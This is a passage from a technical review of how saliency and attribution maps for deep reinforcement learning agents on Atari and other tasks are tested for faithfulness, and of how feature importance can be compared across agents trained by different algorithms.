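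Huber and colleagues applied it to DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game. They tested five perturbation methods: occlusion with a coloured patch, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They measured the similarity between maps by comparing pixel rankings, local image structure and edge directions. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three measures, so a high score indicates similar maps.

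Most of the methods depended on the weights about as strongly as the best methods in the classifier studies. LIME's maps kept similar edges when the weights changed, but this is probably weak evidence about the network. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score and computes the patches from the image, so their outlines don't depend on the weights.

The blur method had a more serious problem. Its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which most directly influences the agent's choice. They tried replacing the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. They also tried scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q value, instead of the squared changes in all the outputs, and this made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

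A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that blurring a region changes the last hidden layer by a vector Δ. If W is the matrix of output weights, the outputs change by WΔ, and the region's score is ½‖WΔ‖². If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are n actions, the average score is

½ n σ² ‖Δ‖²

The randomised map therefore tends to show how much each region changes the hidden layer, whichever random weights the analyst draws. If the trained network's map shows roughly the same thing, the two will look alike. For a single action, the change is a weighted sum of the entries of Δ. This sum can be positive, negative or zero, so new weights can rearrange the map completely.

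This test can only rule methods out, because a method could depend on every weight in the network and still give the wrong region the highest score.

### Uncovering the screen piece by piece

Researchers often use input degradation to test whether the highest-scoring pixels affect the output most. In the deletion version, they cover the pixels in order of importance and record how fast the output falls. Huber and colleagues considered this too similar to how perturbation methods produce their scores, so they used an insertion test instead. They started with a fully covered screen and uncovered 84 of its 7,056 pixels at a time, most important first. The map's score is the area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered.

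They recorded two outputs to separate the state's value from the choice of action. The first was the chosen action's Q value, divided by its value on the original screen. The second was the advantage, defined here as that Q value minus the average Q value over all actions. The table gives the average scores when black pixels covered the screen, with the Q-value score first.

| Map | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
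|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patch | 3.08 / 1.23 | 3.16 / 0.02 | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.28 |
| Blur, squared change | 0.66 / 0.15 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 / 1.70 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| RISE | 1.01 / 0.21 | 3.39 / 0.29 | 2.40 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.21 |
| LIME, SLIC patches | 2.47 / 0.67 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.29 |
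| Random map | 0.53 / 0.06 | 2.13 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders, SARFA had the highest advantage score, but occlusion clearly beat it on the Q value. In Breakout, LIME did best on both. Huber and colleagues conclude that explaining a DQN's choice of action calls for a different method from explaining its estimate of the state's value. Their example maps fit this conclusion. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The displayed score shows how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

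The scores behind these averages vary a lot across states. Occlusion's average in Ms. Pac-Man is 3.08, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and, within their time limit, kept those that did well on the insertion test. The results therefore describe methods tuned for this test, and a map with default settings may do worse.

Factors other than faithfulness can also raise the scores. A map that put the few decisive pixels first would score near 1, because the Q value would return to its original level almost at once. Occlusion scored 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man, so the partly covered screens must on average have had much higher Q values than the real one. This may be because occlusion gives its lowest attribution scores to objects that reduce the Q value, such as ghosts. The test would then uncover the pellets early and the ghosts last, so the agent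 would see food and little danger for most of the test. The blur method squares its attribution scores, so it ignores whether an object raises or lowers the Q value and gets no such benefit. This may partly explain its low test scores.

### The objection to degraded inputs

If the network's output falls when we cover a region of the screen, the region may have mattered, or the network may be responding oddly to an unfamiliar image. A screen that is half black or half random noise never occurs in Atari training. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's function may not be well defined on such images, and Chen and colleagues make a similar objection to random perturbations.

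The insertion results give this objection some support. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a fully covered screen than to the real one. The choice of covering also changed which maps scored well, as in the Q-value results for Ms. Pac-Man.

| Map | Test covers the screen in black | Test covers the screen in random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patch | 3.08 | 0.54 |
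| Occlusion, grey patch | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Occlusion maps made with black patches did well when the test covered the screen in black, but worse than a random map when it used noise. Maps made with grey patches showed the reverse, perhaps because random noise is grey on average. With the original settings, random maps beat every method on the advantage score in Frostbite and Space Invaders when noise covered the screen.

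One response is to run several versions of the test and look for reasons when the results differ. Tomsett and colleagues recommended this in 2020, after finding that degradation tests on image classifiers were sensitive to the type of perturbation. Comparing versions reveals the problem but doesn't show which version to trust.

Huber and colleagues reply that each covering tests something different. Black patches roughly delete objects in Ms. Pac-Man, so SARFA with black circles tests which objects' presence mattered for the choice of action. Random noise does not correspond to removing an object. This is a reasonable defence of the black test in games with a black background, although starting from an empty screen is far more drastic than removing one object.

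Another approach measures the agent's reward instead of its network's outputs. According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers commonly remove the features an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops, or remove the uncritical ones and check that performance barely changes. Total reward is easier to interpret than a Q value on an unfamiliar screen, but the agent still has to act on degraded inputs.

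### Changing the game instead of the picture

The most direct reply is to change the game and let it draw the new screen. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Blurring a tunnel in Breakout's wall changes only the pixels, whereas moving the tunnel in Toybox changes the game itself and results in a screen that the game can produce.

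The change also has to preserve what the hypothesis is about. Shifting the whole wall sideways, for example, preserves the tunnel. But moving the player in a maze changes its distance from every enemy at once, so the researcher can't tell which of those changes mattered.

They tested three hypotheses on agents trained with A2C, and drew gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

#### Tunnels in Breakout

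Saliency maps of Breakout agents often highlight a tunnel in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim the ball at them. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the wall moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks left and right. The highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the highlight still did not follow the tunnel as expected. They conclude that the highlight's strength depends heavily on the tunnel's location.

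This counts against the idea that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they appear. But the researchers measured saliency on the tunnel and did not measure where the agent sent the ball. The agent might still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them.

#### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. This suggested the hypothesis that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point. To test this, Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each alteration.

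All four changes altered the agent's total reward, typically because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so one explained at most 8 per cent of the variation in the other. Only one of these four weak correlations was statistically significant according to the main text, but the appendix table lists very small p-values for three.

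The researchers conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour. However, the maps correctly flagged one feature, the score, which a human player can ignore. Changing the score affected how the agent played, but the maps could not show how the agent used it or how badly the agent would do with a different one. Changing the game avoids impossible graphics, but it can still create situations that the agent never met in training. For example, some of the altered inputs had a score that counted down from 3,000, which never happens in normal play.

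#### Enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. They tested for one because nearby enemies looked more salient by eye, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid them. Over 1,000 ordinary frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

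The blur maps are a better example of why the intervention matters. In ordinary play, each of the five enemies was slightly more salient when it was nearer, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 and no longer showed a consistent pattern. The original correlations were probably produced by something else about the situations in which enemies came close.

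#### What a failed hypothesis means

Huber and colleagues point out that a hypothesis can fail because the map is unfaithful or because a person read too much into a faithful map. The Breakout map could correctly show that those pixels affect the logits even if the story about tunnels is wrong. These case studies therefore test interpretations of maps more than the attribution methods. The approach also takes a lot of human effort and works best with a game the researcher can modify. Atrey and colleagues suggest that researchers without one could still make some of the changes, such as shifting the bricks, by carefully editing the image.

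### Rebuilding the action from the scores

Chen and colleagues test whether the attributions contain enough information to reproduce the agent's decision, a procedure they call action reconstruction. They calculate each feature's attribution for every action and label the feature with the action that receives the highest score. In Pac-Man, for example, a pellet whose presence most favours "west" gets the label "west". The most common label is the predicted action. The agreement score is the share of frames in which this prediction matches the action the agent would take.

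When features were scored by votes alone, pellets and ghosts on the far side of the maze sometimes got very high scores, although the agent would need many steps to reach them. Chen and colleagues therefore added a measure called reachability, which relies on prior knowledge of each game. It is the distance along the grid in Pac-Man, the straight-line distance in Space Invaders, and one plus the number of bricks in the way in Breakout. One version of the method counts only features within a chosen distance, and another gives nearby features more weight. As a check, they altered all the features at a given distance in Pac-Man and found that altering distant ones rarely changed the agent's action.

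The table shows the agreement scores for the version with a distance limit, using the best limit for each entry.

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man on a simple grid | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Breakout | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

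Occlusion did best in three of the four games. On the simple grid, where the input lists the exact position of every object, it predicted two thirds of the actions. The gradient methods did barely better there than random guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time with four possible moves. In the Atari games, even the best method predicted fewer than half of the actions. In both versions of Pac-Man, though, the predictions were based only on the pellets, so they were unlikely to match a move made to escape a ghost.

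A low score could mean either that the attributions are wrong or that the voting rule is too simple. For example, an agent may turn west because a pellet is there and no ghost is near it, but separate votes can't express that combination. Part of the score also comes from human knowledge of the game, through the reachability measure. The scores are probably optimistic because the researchers picked each distance limit to maximise agreement. They interpret the best limit as how far ahead the agent looks, but it may only be the distance at which the voting rule works best.

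High agreement can also be misleading, because a pellet's label can partly repeat the action it is supposed to predict. Chen and colleagues calculated most of their attributions from the outputs after a softmax, which gave higher agreement than the outputs before it. If the softmax gives "west" a probability of 0.97, removing a pellet can lower any other action's probability by at most 0.03. If removing the pellet lowers the probability of "west" by more than that, the pellet is labeled "west" wherever it is.

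### Planted pixels and human judges

Researchers rarely know which features an agent uses, so they usually have nothing to check an attribution map against. Greydanus and colleagues got around this by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, in which one bright pixel marked the action that a strong expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained new agents to imitate the expert, which these agents could do using the hints alone. Control agents received the same training with random hints, so they had to learn from the game.

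After three million frames, the agents that relied on hint pixels and the control agents all played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them. In all three games, the blur maps clearly highlighted the hint pixels for the first group and distinguished it from the controls.

They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

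| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing the maps, 67.7 per cent of respondents said the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball to make decisions. Afterwards, the same share said it mainly used the hint pixels.

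The maps probably helped, but every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could come from watching the same clips twice. The task was also easy in one respect, because the hints were separate from the game and had no role in it. Anyone who saw them highlighted could guess that something was wrong, yet more than 40 per cent of the students still failed to pick the control agent. A real agent may rely on a subtler cue, such as the position of its own paddle.

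Studies with people also can't establish that a map is faithful. Huber and colleagues warn that such studies may only measure how convincing the maps look. Comparing maps with human gaze can't establish faithfulness either. Beylier and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which the saliency maps of PPO agents moved closer to human gaze as the agents improved at Atari games. This suggests that the agents came to rely on the parts of the screen that people watch, but only if the maps were faithful.

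*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the case of the hint pixels, and that nobody knows the true reason for a deep network's decision. It proposes testing attribution methods on a differentiable version of the Atari console, because the console's workings are complex but fully known, so researchers can check whether a method recovers them. A method that succeeds there might still fail on a trained agent, whose network works differently from a console.

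### Which agents the tests cover

Most of these tests covered only one or two kinds of agent.

| Test | Agents |
|---|---|
| Weight randomisation and insertion, Huber and colleagues | DQN, four Atari games |
| Changes to the game, Atrey and colleagues | A2C, Breakout and Amidar |
| Action reconstruction, Chen and colleagues | DQN on Pac-Man, A3C on three Atari games |
| Hint pixels, Greydanus and colleagues | Actor-critic networks trained to imitate an expert, three Atari games |

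Chen and colleagues describe all their agents as DQNs in the main text, but according to their appendix, the agents for the three Atari games came from Greydanus and colleagues, who trained them with A3C. Chen and colleagues' results therefore also cover actor-critic agents. The hint-pixel agents learned by supervised imitation, so that study tests the maps on a policy network, but not one trained with rewards.

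None of the four covers an agent with continuous actions, such as DDPG or SAC, or a language model trained with GRPO. Huber and colleagues expect their findings about the blur method's formula, and about the difference between action choice and state value, to hold for other agents with discrete actions, including those without visual inputs. They say continuous actions would need further adjustments.

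Their tests would be easy to extend to A3C or PPO. An insertion test could record V for the critic's map and the difference between two logits for the actor's. Weight randomisation could also test whether a method distinguishes the actor's output from the critic's. If the actor and the critic share every layer except the last, randomising only the actor's output weights should change the actor's map and leave the critic's unchanged. A gradient map of the last hidden layer, rather than of an output, would fail this test because it doesn't depend on the output weights.

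## How can feature importance be compared between agents trained by different algorithms?

A developer who has trained a DQN and a PPO agent on the same task may want to know which of them depends more on a particular sensor. Raw attribution scores can't be used to decide this, because a DQN's scores are in units of reward, while the differences between a PPO agent's logits depend partly on how long it trained. If the door sensor scores 9 for the DQN's Q(right) and 4.6 for the PPO agent's logit difference, the DQN doesn't necessarily depend more on that sensor.

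Dividing each agent's scores by their total removes the units but also hides how strongly the agent reacts, because the results sum to 1 even for an agent that barely responds to any of its features.

The agents also visit different states. If the PPO agent always turns left, it rarely sees what lies along the right-hand corridor, so features there get a low average score over its episodes, even if they would strongly affect its network's output.

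### A procedure for comparing agents

A fair comparison needs four steps:

1. Fix the features and the removal rule. Every agent should lose the same object, from the same input frames, and receive the same replacement. If the replacements come from recorded states, draw them from one pool. Using each agent's own experience would give each agent a different removal rule.
2. Score every agent on a shared set of states, with equal numbers from each agent's episodes, and then on the states it visits itself.
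3. Measure something that every agent has. All agents choose actions and earn a return, but only some have Q values, logits or V.
4. Train several agents with each algorithm, and check that agents from different algorithms differ more than agents from the same one.

Importance scores computed on a shared set of states show how the agents' networks respond to the same situations, though some of those situations may be unfamiliar to an agent. Scores computed on an agent's own states also reflect which states it tends to visit. If a feature matters on the shared states but not on the agent's own, the agent would use the feature but seldom reaches states where it makes a difference.

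### Two measures that every agent has

One measure is the change in the action distribution when the analyst hides feature i. Write s₋ᵢ for the state with that feature replaced. The total variation distance is

TVᵢ(s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π(a|s₋ᵢ)|

where the sum covers all actions. It is 0 if hiding the feature changes nothing and 1 if the agent switches entirely to actions it would otherwise never take. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is an alternative:

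KLᵢ(s) = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/π(a|s₋ᵢ)]

It has no upper limit and is more sensitive when an action the agent normally takes becomes very rare. Adding a constant to all the logits changes neither measure, because both depend only on probabilities.

The other measure is the change in return when the feature stays hidden throughout an episode:

ΔJᵢ = J(π) − J(π₋ᵢ)

J is the average return over many episodes, and π₋ᵢ is the same agent acting with feature i hidden at every step. The Shapley outcome game in SVERL hides features at only one state, whereas hiding a feature at every step means early mistakes can lead the agent into states where it makes more mistakes. Every agent must be scored with the same reward function and discount factor, even if some trained on clipped rewards.

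Suppose the delivery robot now makes two decisions per episode. It first chooses between a left and a right corridor, which are equally long and lead to the same storeroom. One corridor, picked at random, is lit, and the robot has learned to follow the light. In the storeroom, the parcel is placed at random on shelf A or shelf B, and a label shows which. Choosing the correct shelf earns 10 and choosing the wrong one earns nothing. We hide the light by always reporting "left" and the label by always reporting "A". The DQN agent always follows both signals, and the PPO agent follows each with probability 0.9.

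| Feature hidden | DQN, average total variation | DQN, drop in return | PPO, average total variation | PPO, drop in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Label | 0.25 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 |

For the DQN, hiding the light reverses the choice of corridor in half of the episodes and never changes the choice of shelf, so the fraction of decisions changed is 0.25. The light and the label affect behaviour equally, but only the label affects the return.

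The measures can also differ in the opposite direction. If hiding a feature changes one action in a thousand-step episode, the average total variation is about 0.001, but that one action may crash the robot.

### What a greedy policy does to the measures

For a DQN that always takes its highest-valued action, hiding a feature produces a total variation of either 0 or 1 in each state, and the average is the share of states where the action changes. A feature that shrinks the gap between two Q values without reversing it scores zero.

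KL divergence does not work for a greedy value-based agent, because it is infinite whenever the action changes. Letting the agent act at random some of the time makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on how often the agent does so. With two actions, the divergence when the action changes is 2.65 if the agent picks at random 10 per cent of the time, and 5.24 if it does so 1 per cent of the time. Total variation changes much less, from 0.90 to 0.99. A softmax over the Q values would give graded scores, but they would depend on the temperature.

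Part of the difference between two agents may come from how they select actions. If the PPO agent in the example always took its most probable action, its results would match the DQN's exactly. An analyst should therefore compare the agents as deployed, and then again with both acting greedily.

The return needs no such adjustment, but a greedy agent in a deterministic game may play the same episode every time. Ten runs from the same start then provide only one observation. Removing a feature can also trap the agent in a loop, so that a single changed action causes a large drop in return.

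For continuous actions, total variation is 1 if a deterministic agent such as DDPG changes its steering by any amount. The distance between the two steering commands, divided by the steering range, is more informative. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared change in the mean divided by 2σ². An agent with half the standard deviation therefore has four times the KL divergence for the same change in mean steering.

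### Which states should count most?

A plain average gives a quiet stretch of corridor the same weight as a junction. The analyst can instead give each state a weight w(s) and compute

Σ w(s) TVᵢ(s) / Σ w(s)

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measured a state's importance as the gap between its best and worst Q values:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

One study used this method to pick clips for short videos of Ms. Pac-Man agents. Forty people watched videos of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better agent more often with these clips than with random clips or with the first clips of a game.

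In the storeroom example, the Q gap is 0 at the junction and 10 at the shelves. Weighting by this gap changes the DQN's total variation from 0.25 for both features to 0 for the light and 0.5 for the label, which is consistent with the return.

Amir and Amir note that the gap between the highest and lowest Q values may be a poor guide to importance when there are many actions, since the agent would never take the worst one. They add that importance is computed from each agent's own Q values, so a weak agent's values may give a critical state low importance. If each agent's attributions are weighted by its own Q values, the averages for two agents will therefore emphasise different states. Using the same weights for every agent avoids this. These weights could be the average of the agents' importance values, an approach Amir and Amir suggest exploring. If the agents have different reward scales,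 their Q values need rescaling first, or the agent with the largest values will dominate the average.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) defines critical states as those where the policy strongly prefers a few actions. An analyst can detect them from action values or from low entropy, which can be computed even for a policy-gradient agent that has no Q values. Action values were more reliable in practice, because details of the environment, such as action clipping, may allow a policy's entropy to stay high. Entropy also can't be used to weight states for a greedy DQN, since it is zero in every state.

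The two weights can rank the same states in opposite orders. In the table, confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of actions.

| State | Q values | Action probabilities | Q gap | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe exits, one fatal | 10, 10, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 10 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| One exit slightly better | 10, 9, 9 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

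The state with a fatal exit ranks first by Q gap, because a wrong action there would be disastrous, but second by confidence, because the agent has no preference between the two safe exits. The Q gap is the better guide to danger, but it measures how much value the worst action would lose, rather than how much is lost by the change that actually occurs. A feature that only makes the agent swap one safe exit for the other would get a high total variation and a high weight, although the swap doesn't reduce the expected return.

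In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) multiplied the Q gap by another term. For this term, they tried the confidence above, the temporal-difference error, the chosen action's Q value relative to the other actions, and two measures of progress based on V. They averaged the product over each trajectory and ranked trajectories recorded while PPO agents were learning by this average. The table shows the five top-ranked trajectories in LunarLander.

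| Weight | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Q gap alone | 116.87 | 1,000 steps |
| Q gap × confidence | 121.27 | 871 steps |
| Q gap × relative Q value | 188.12 | 433.2 steps |
| Q gap × V relative to the final state's V | 207.13 | 319.2 steps |

In Acrobot, where an agent swings a two-link arm up to a target height, the differences were small, and adding confidence did slightly worse than using the Q gap alone. Clifford and colleagues also tried the KL divergence between the policy and a reference distribution, but dropped it because the results depended heavily on the reference and they had no principled way to choose one.

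These results show which weights identify successful trajectories, but not which ones identify the states where a feature matters. Multiplying by V favours states with high expected return, so it could give little weight to a state just before a crash. Clifford and colleagues also don't explain how they obtained action values from PPO's critic, which normally estimates only V. A shared Q gap is easier to justify for comparing features.

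### Should an explanation match actions or rewards?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that attribution methods should look for the features that matter to an agent's reward, because reward is its goal. Most methods instead look for the features that the agent needs to reproduce its actions. If a car avoids a collision whether it steers left by 0.12 or 0.15, a feature that only determines the exact angle is irrelevant to the result.

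Their method, RL-in-RL, trains a second network to produce a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The original policy π stays fixed and acts on the masked screen. The mask network maximises

−[R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(m ⊙ s))]² − α Σ m

The first term penalises differences between the rewards earned with and without the mask. The second penalises large masks, because a mask of all ones would match the reward perfectly but explain nothing. Yang and colleagues train the mask network with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, because they can't backpropagate from the reward through the environment. Each training episode lasts one step, so that the actions chosen with and without the mask start from the same state. A longer version compares rewards over several steps.

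They tested the masks by letting the policy see only what each one kept.

| Game | RL-in-RL | Action matching | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The action-matching masks did almost as well as RL-in-RL, so this test gives little reason to prefer a reward-based method. The stronger evidence comes from Duckietown, a driving simulator. Action matching highlighted the left white, middle yellow and right white lines on the road, while RL-in-RL usually highlighted only the right white line. Yang and colleagues then removed one line at a time for whole episodes and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Removing the right line lowered the return sharply, removing the left line lowered it slightly, and removing the yellow line hardly affected it.

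They conclude that the attention to the yellow line was redundant. It was redundant for the return, but it may still have affected the steering, just as the light affected the robot's choice of corridor. They measured how far the masked agent's actions diverged from the original agent's on roads with zero, one and three yellow lines. The divergence fell as the number of lines rose, which suggests that the lines help a mask reproduce the exact actions. But this measurement doesn't show how much the original agent's actions change when the line disappears.

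They also retrained the policy on roads without a yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line. They take this as proof that the method finds irrelevant features. However, a policy that never saw a yellow line in training had no chance to learn to ignore it, so the line may have changed its output.

Matching rewards is a weak test in the many games where most actions earn zero reward at most steps, because an empty mask would match the next reward perfectly. Matching rewards over several steps reduces this problem. Yang and colleagues accept that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do, and suggest using it alongside reward matching. The distribution and return measures complement each other in the same way.

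### Attention trajectories across four algorithms

Beylier and colleagues made the most direct comparison between algorithms. They trained ten agents with each of A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns instead of only the average. The agents played Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

Their metric is the share of LRP relevance that falls on each object, which they call attention, although the networks have no attention mechanism. For an object o, it is

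h(o) = (1/|X|) Σ Σ R_k(x) × R_o⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

Here R_k(x) is the relevance of hidden unit k on screen x, and R_o⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part of that relevance that reaches the object's pixels. The sums cover the screens in a set X and the most relevant hidden units. Repeating the measurement during training gives an attention trajectory.

In Breakout, agents trained with DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all shifted their attention early in training from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their results improved noticeably. By the end of training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for the A2C and PPO agents.

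Beylier and colleagues tested the differences formally by comparing the distances between the final profiles of agents trained by the same algorithm with the distances between those of agents trained by different algorithms. Their statistic R is 0 if the algorithms are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate completely. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

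They then changed the colour of Breakout's bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original

The relative change in reward, Δr, approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN during training, so these agents failed almost completely. It stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. The formula for Δr suits Breakout, where rewards are never negative. In Pong, an agent whose reward fell from −10 to −20 would get a Δr of +1, which looks like an improvement.

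This is good evidence that the profiles captured a real difference in behaviour. However, recolouring the bricks shows only that DQN and QR-DQN could not cope with a new colour. It doesn't measure how much worse they would do without any information about the bricks.

The cause may be the memory of past steps that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. When Beylier and colleagues increased this memory from 100 steps to 100,000 or more, attention to the bricks rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. The PPO agents also had a different discount factor, 0.98 instead of 0.99, so the study compares algorithms with particular settings rather than value-based and policy-gradient learning in general.

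The shared screens came from trained and untrained A2C agents, so using them could favour A2C. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with newly generated screens at each measurement. The amounts of attention differed at some points during DQN and QR-DQN training, but the final profiles were similar.

The same metric distinguishes agents that differ only in their rewards. In a custom two-ball version of Pong, A2C agents concentrated on the first ball when only that ball earned points, and on the second when returning it also earned a reward. In 100 trials where they could reach only one ball, they mostly went for the one they had paid more attention to.

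### Human gaze as a common reference

Another way to put agents on the same scale is to compare each one with people. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on expert players' eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look on any Atari screen. They compared its predictions with blur-based saliency maps of PPO agents in six games.

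The average correlation between the maps and human gaze rose from 0.170 for untrained networks to 0.320 after training. During training, this similarity to human gaze correlated with the game score at 0.813 on average. That doesn't show that more human-like attention caused the improvement, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

Guo and colleagues also tested six other algorithms, including DQN, Rainbow, A2C and two evolutionary methods, on the screens sampled from a PPO agent's games. Agents with higher scores tended to have more human-like maps (average correlation 0.631 over five games). This supports a general link between the two, but agents can match human gaze equally well while relying on different objects.

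The study also shows why the agents should share a discount factor. PPO agents matched human gaze best with a discount factor of 0.9. In Breakout, agents trained with 0.9 focused on the ball, while those trained with 0.9999 focused on the number of lives left. If two algorithms used different discount factors, an analyst could mistake this effect for a difference between the algorithms.

Comparing agents' maps with human gaze can also suggest why an agent fails. Just before the agents lost a life in Montezuma's Revenge, their maps were less human-like than usual, and in one example the agent overlooked an enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more human-like than usual before a death, which suggests that the agents detected the ghosts but responded badly. However, people can track objects without looking at them, so a mismatch does not prove that the agent is attending to something irrelevant.

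### Comparing a specific behaviour

Total variation shows how much an agent's actions change, but not whether the change is one that the developer cares about. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, with larger numbers meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they collect observations in which another car is close ahead and average the probability that the agent does anything except slow down:

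m(π) = average of [1 − π(slower|o)]

Every policy is evaluated on the same observations o, so the calculation needs only action probabilities and no new episodes. An analyst can compare two agents by hiding a feature in all the observations and measuring how much m changes for each agent. If hiding the distance to the car ahead raises m by 0.4 for one agent and 0.1 for another, the first agent's restraint depends more on that reading.

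Rachum and colleagues suggest a Shapley version of this idea. It would use the form of SVERL that hides features at every state, but with m in place of the return. They have not implemented it, and they estimate that exact calculations are practical only up to about 20 features.

The definition of m doesn't refer to the training algorithm, so it applies equally to a DQN, a PPO agent or a language model. However, some uses of m depend on the kind of policy. Rachum and colleagues want to differentiate m with respect to the network's weights, which works for a softmax policy. It doesn't work for a greedy DQN, because its action probabilities jump between 0 and 1 and their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

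The choice of observations can also favour one agent. Rachum and colleagues give the example of two cars that both overtake, one moving left 20 metres behind the next car and the other at 10 metres. A measure based only on the 20-metre observation would suggest that the second car doesn't overtake. A policy may also act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, and if the chosen observations include these, its score would reflect behaviour that never occurs. Checking how often each agent reaches the chosen observations would reveal this problem.
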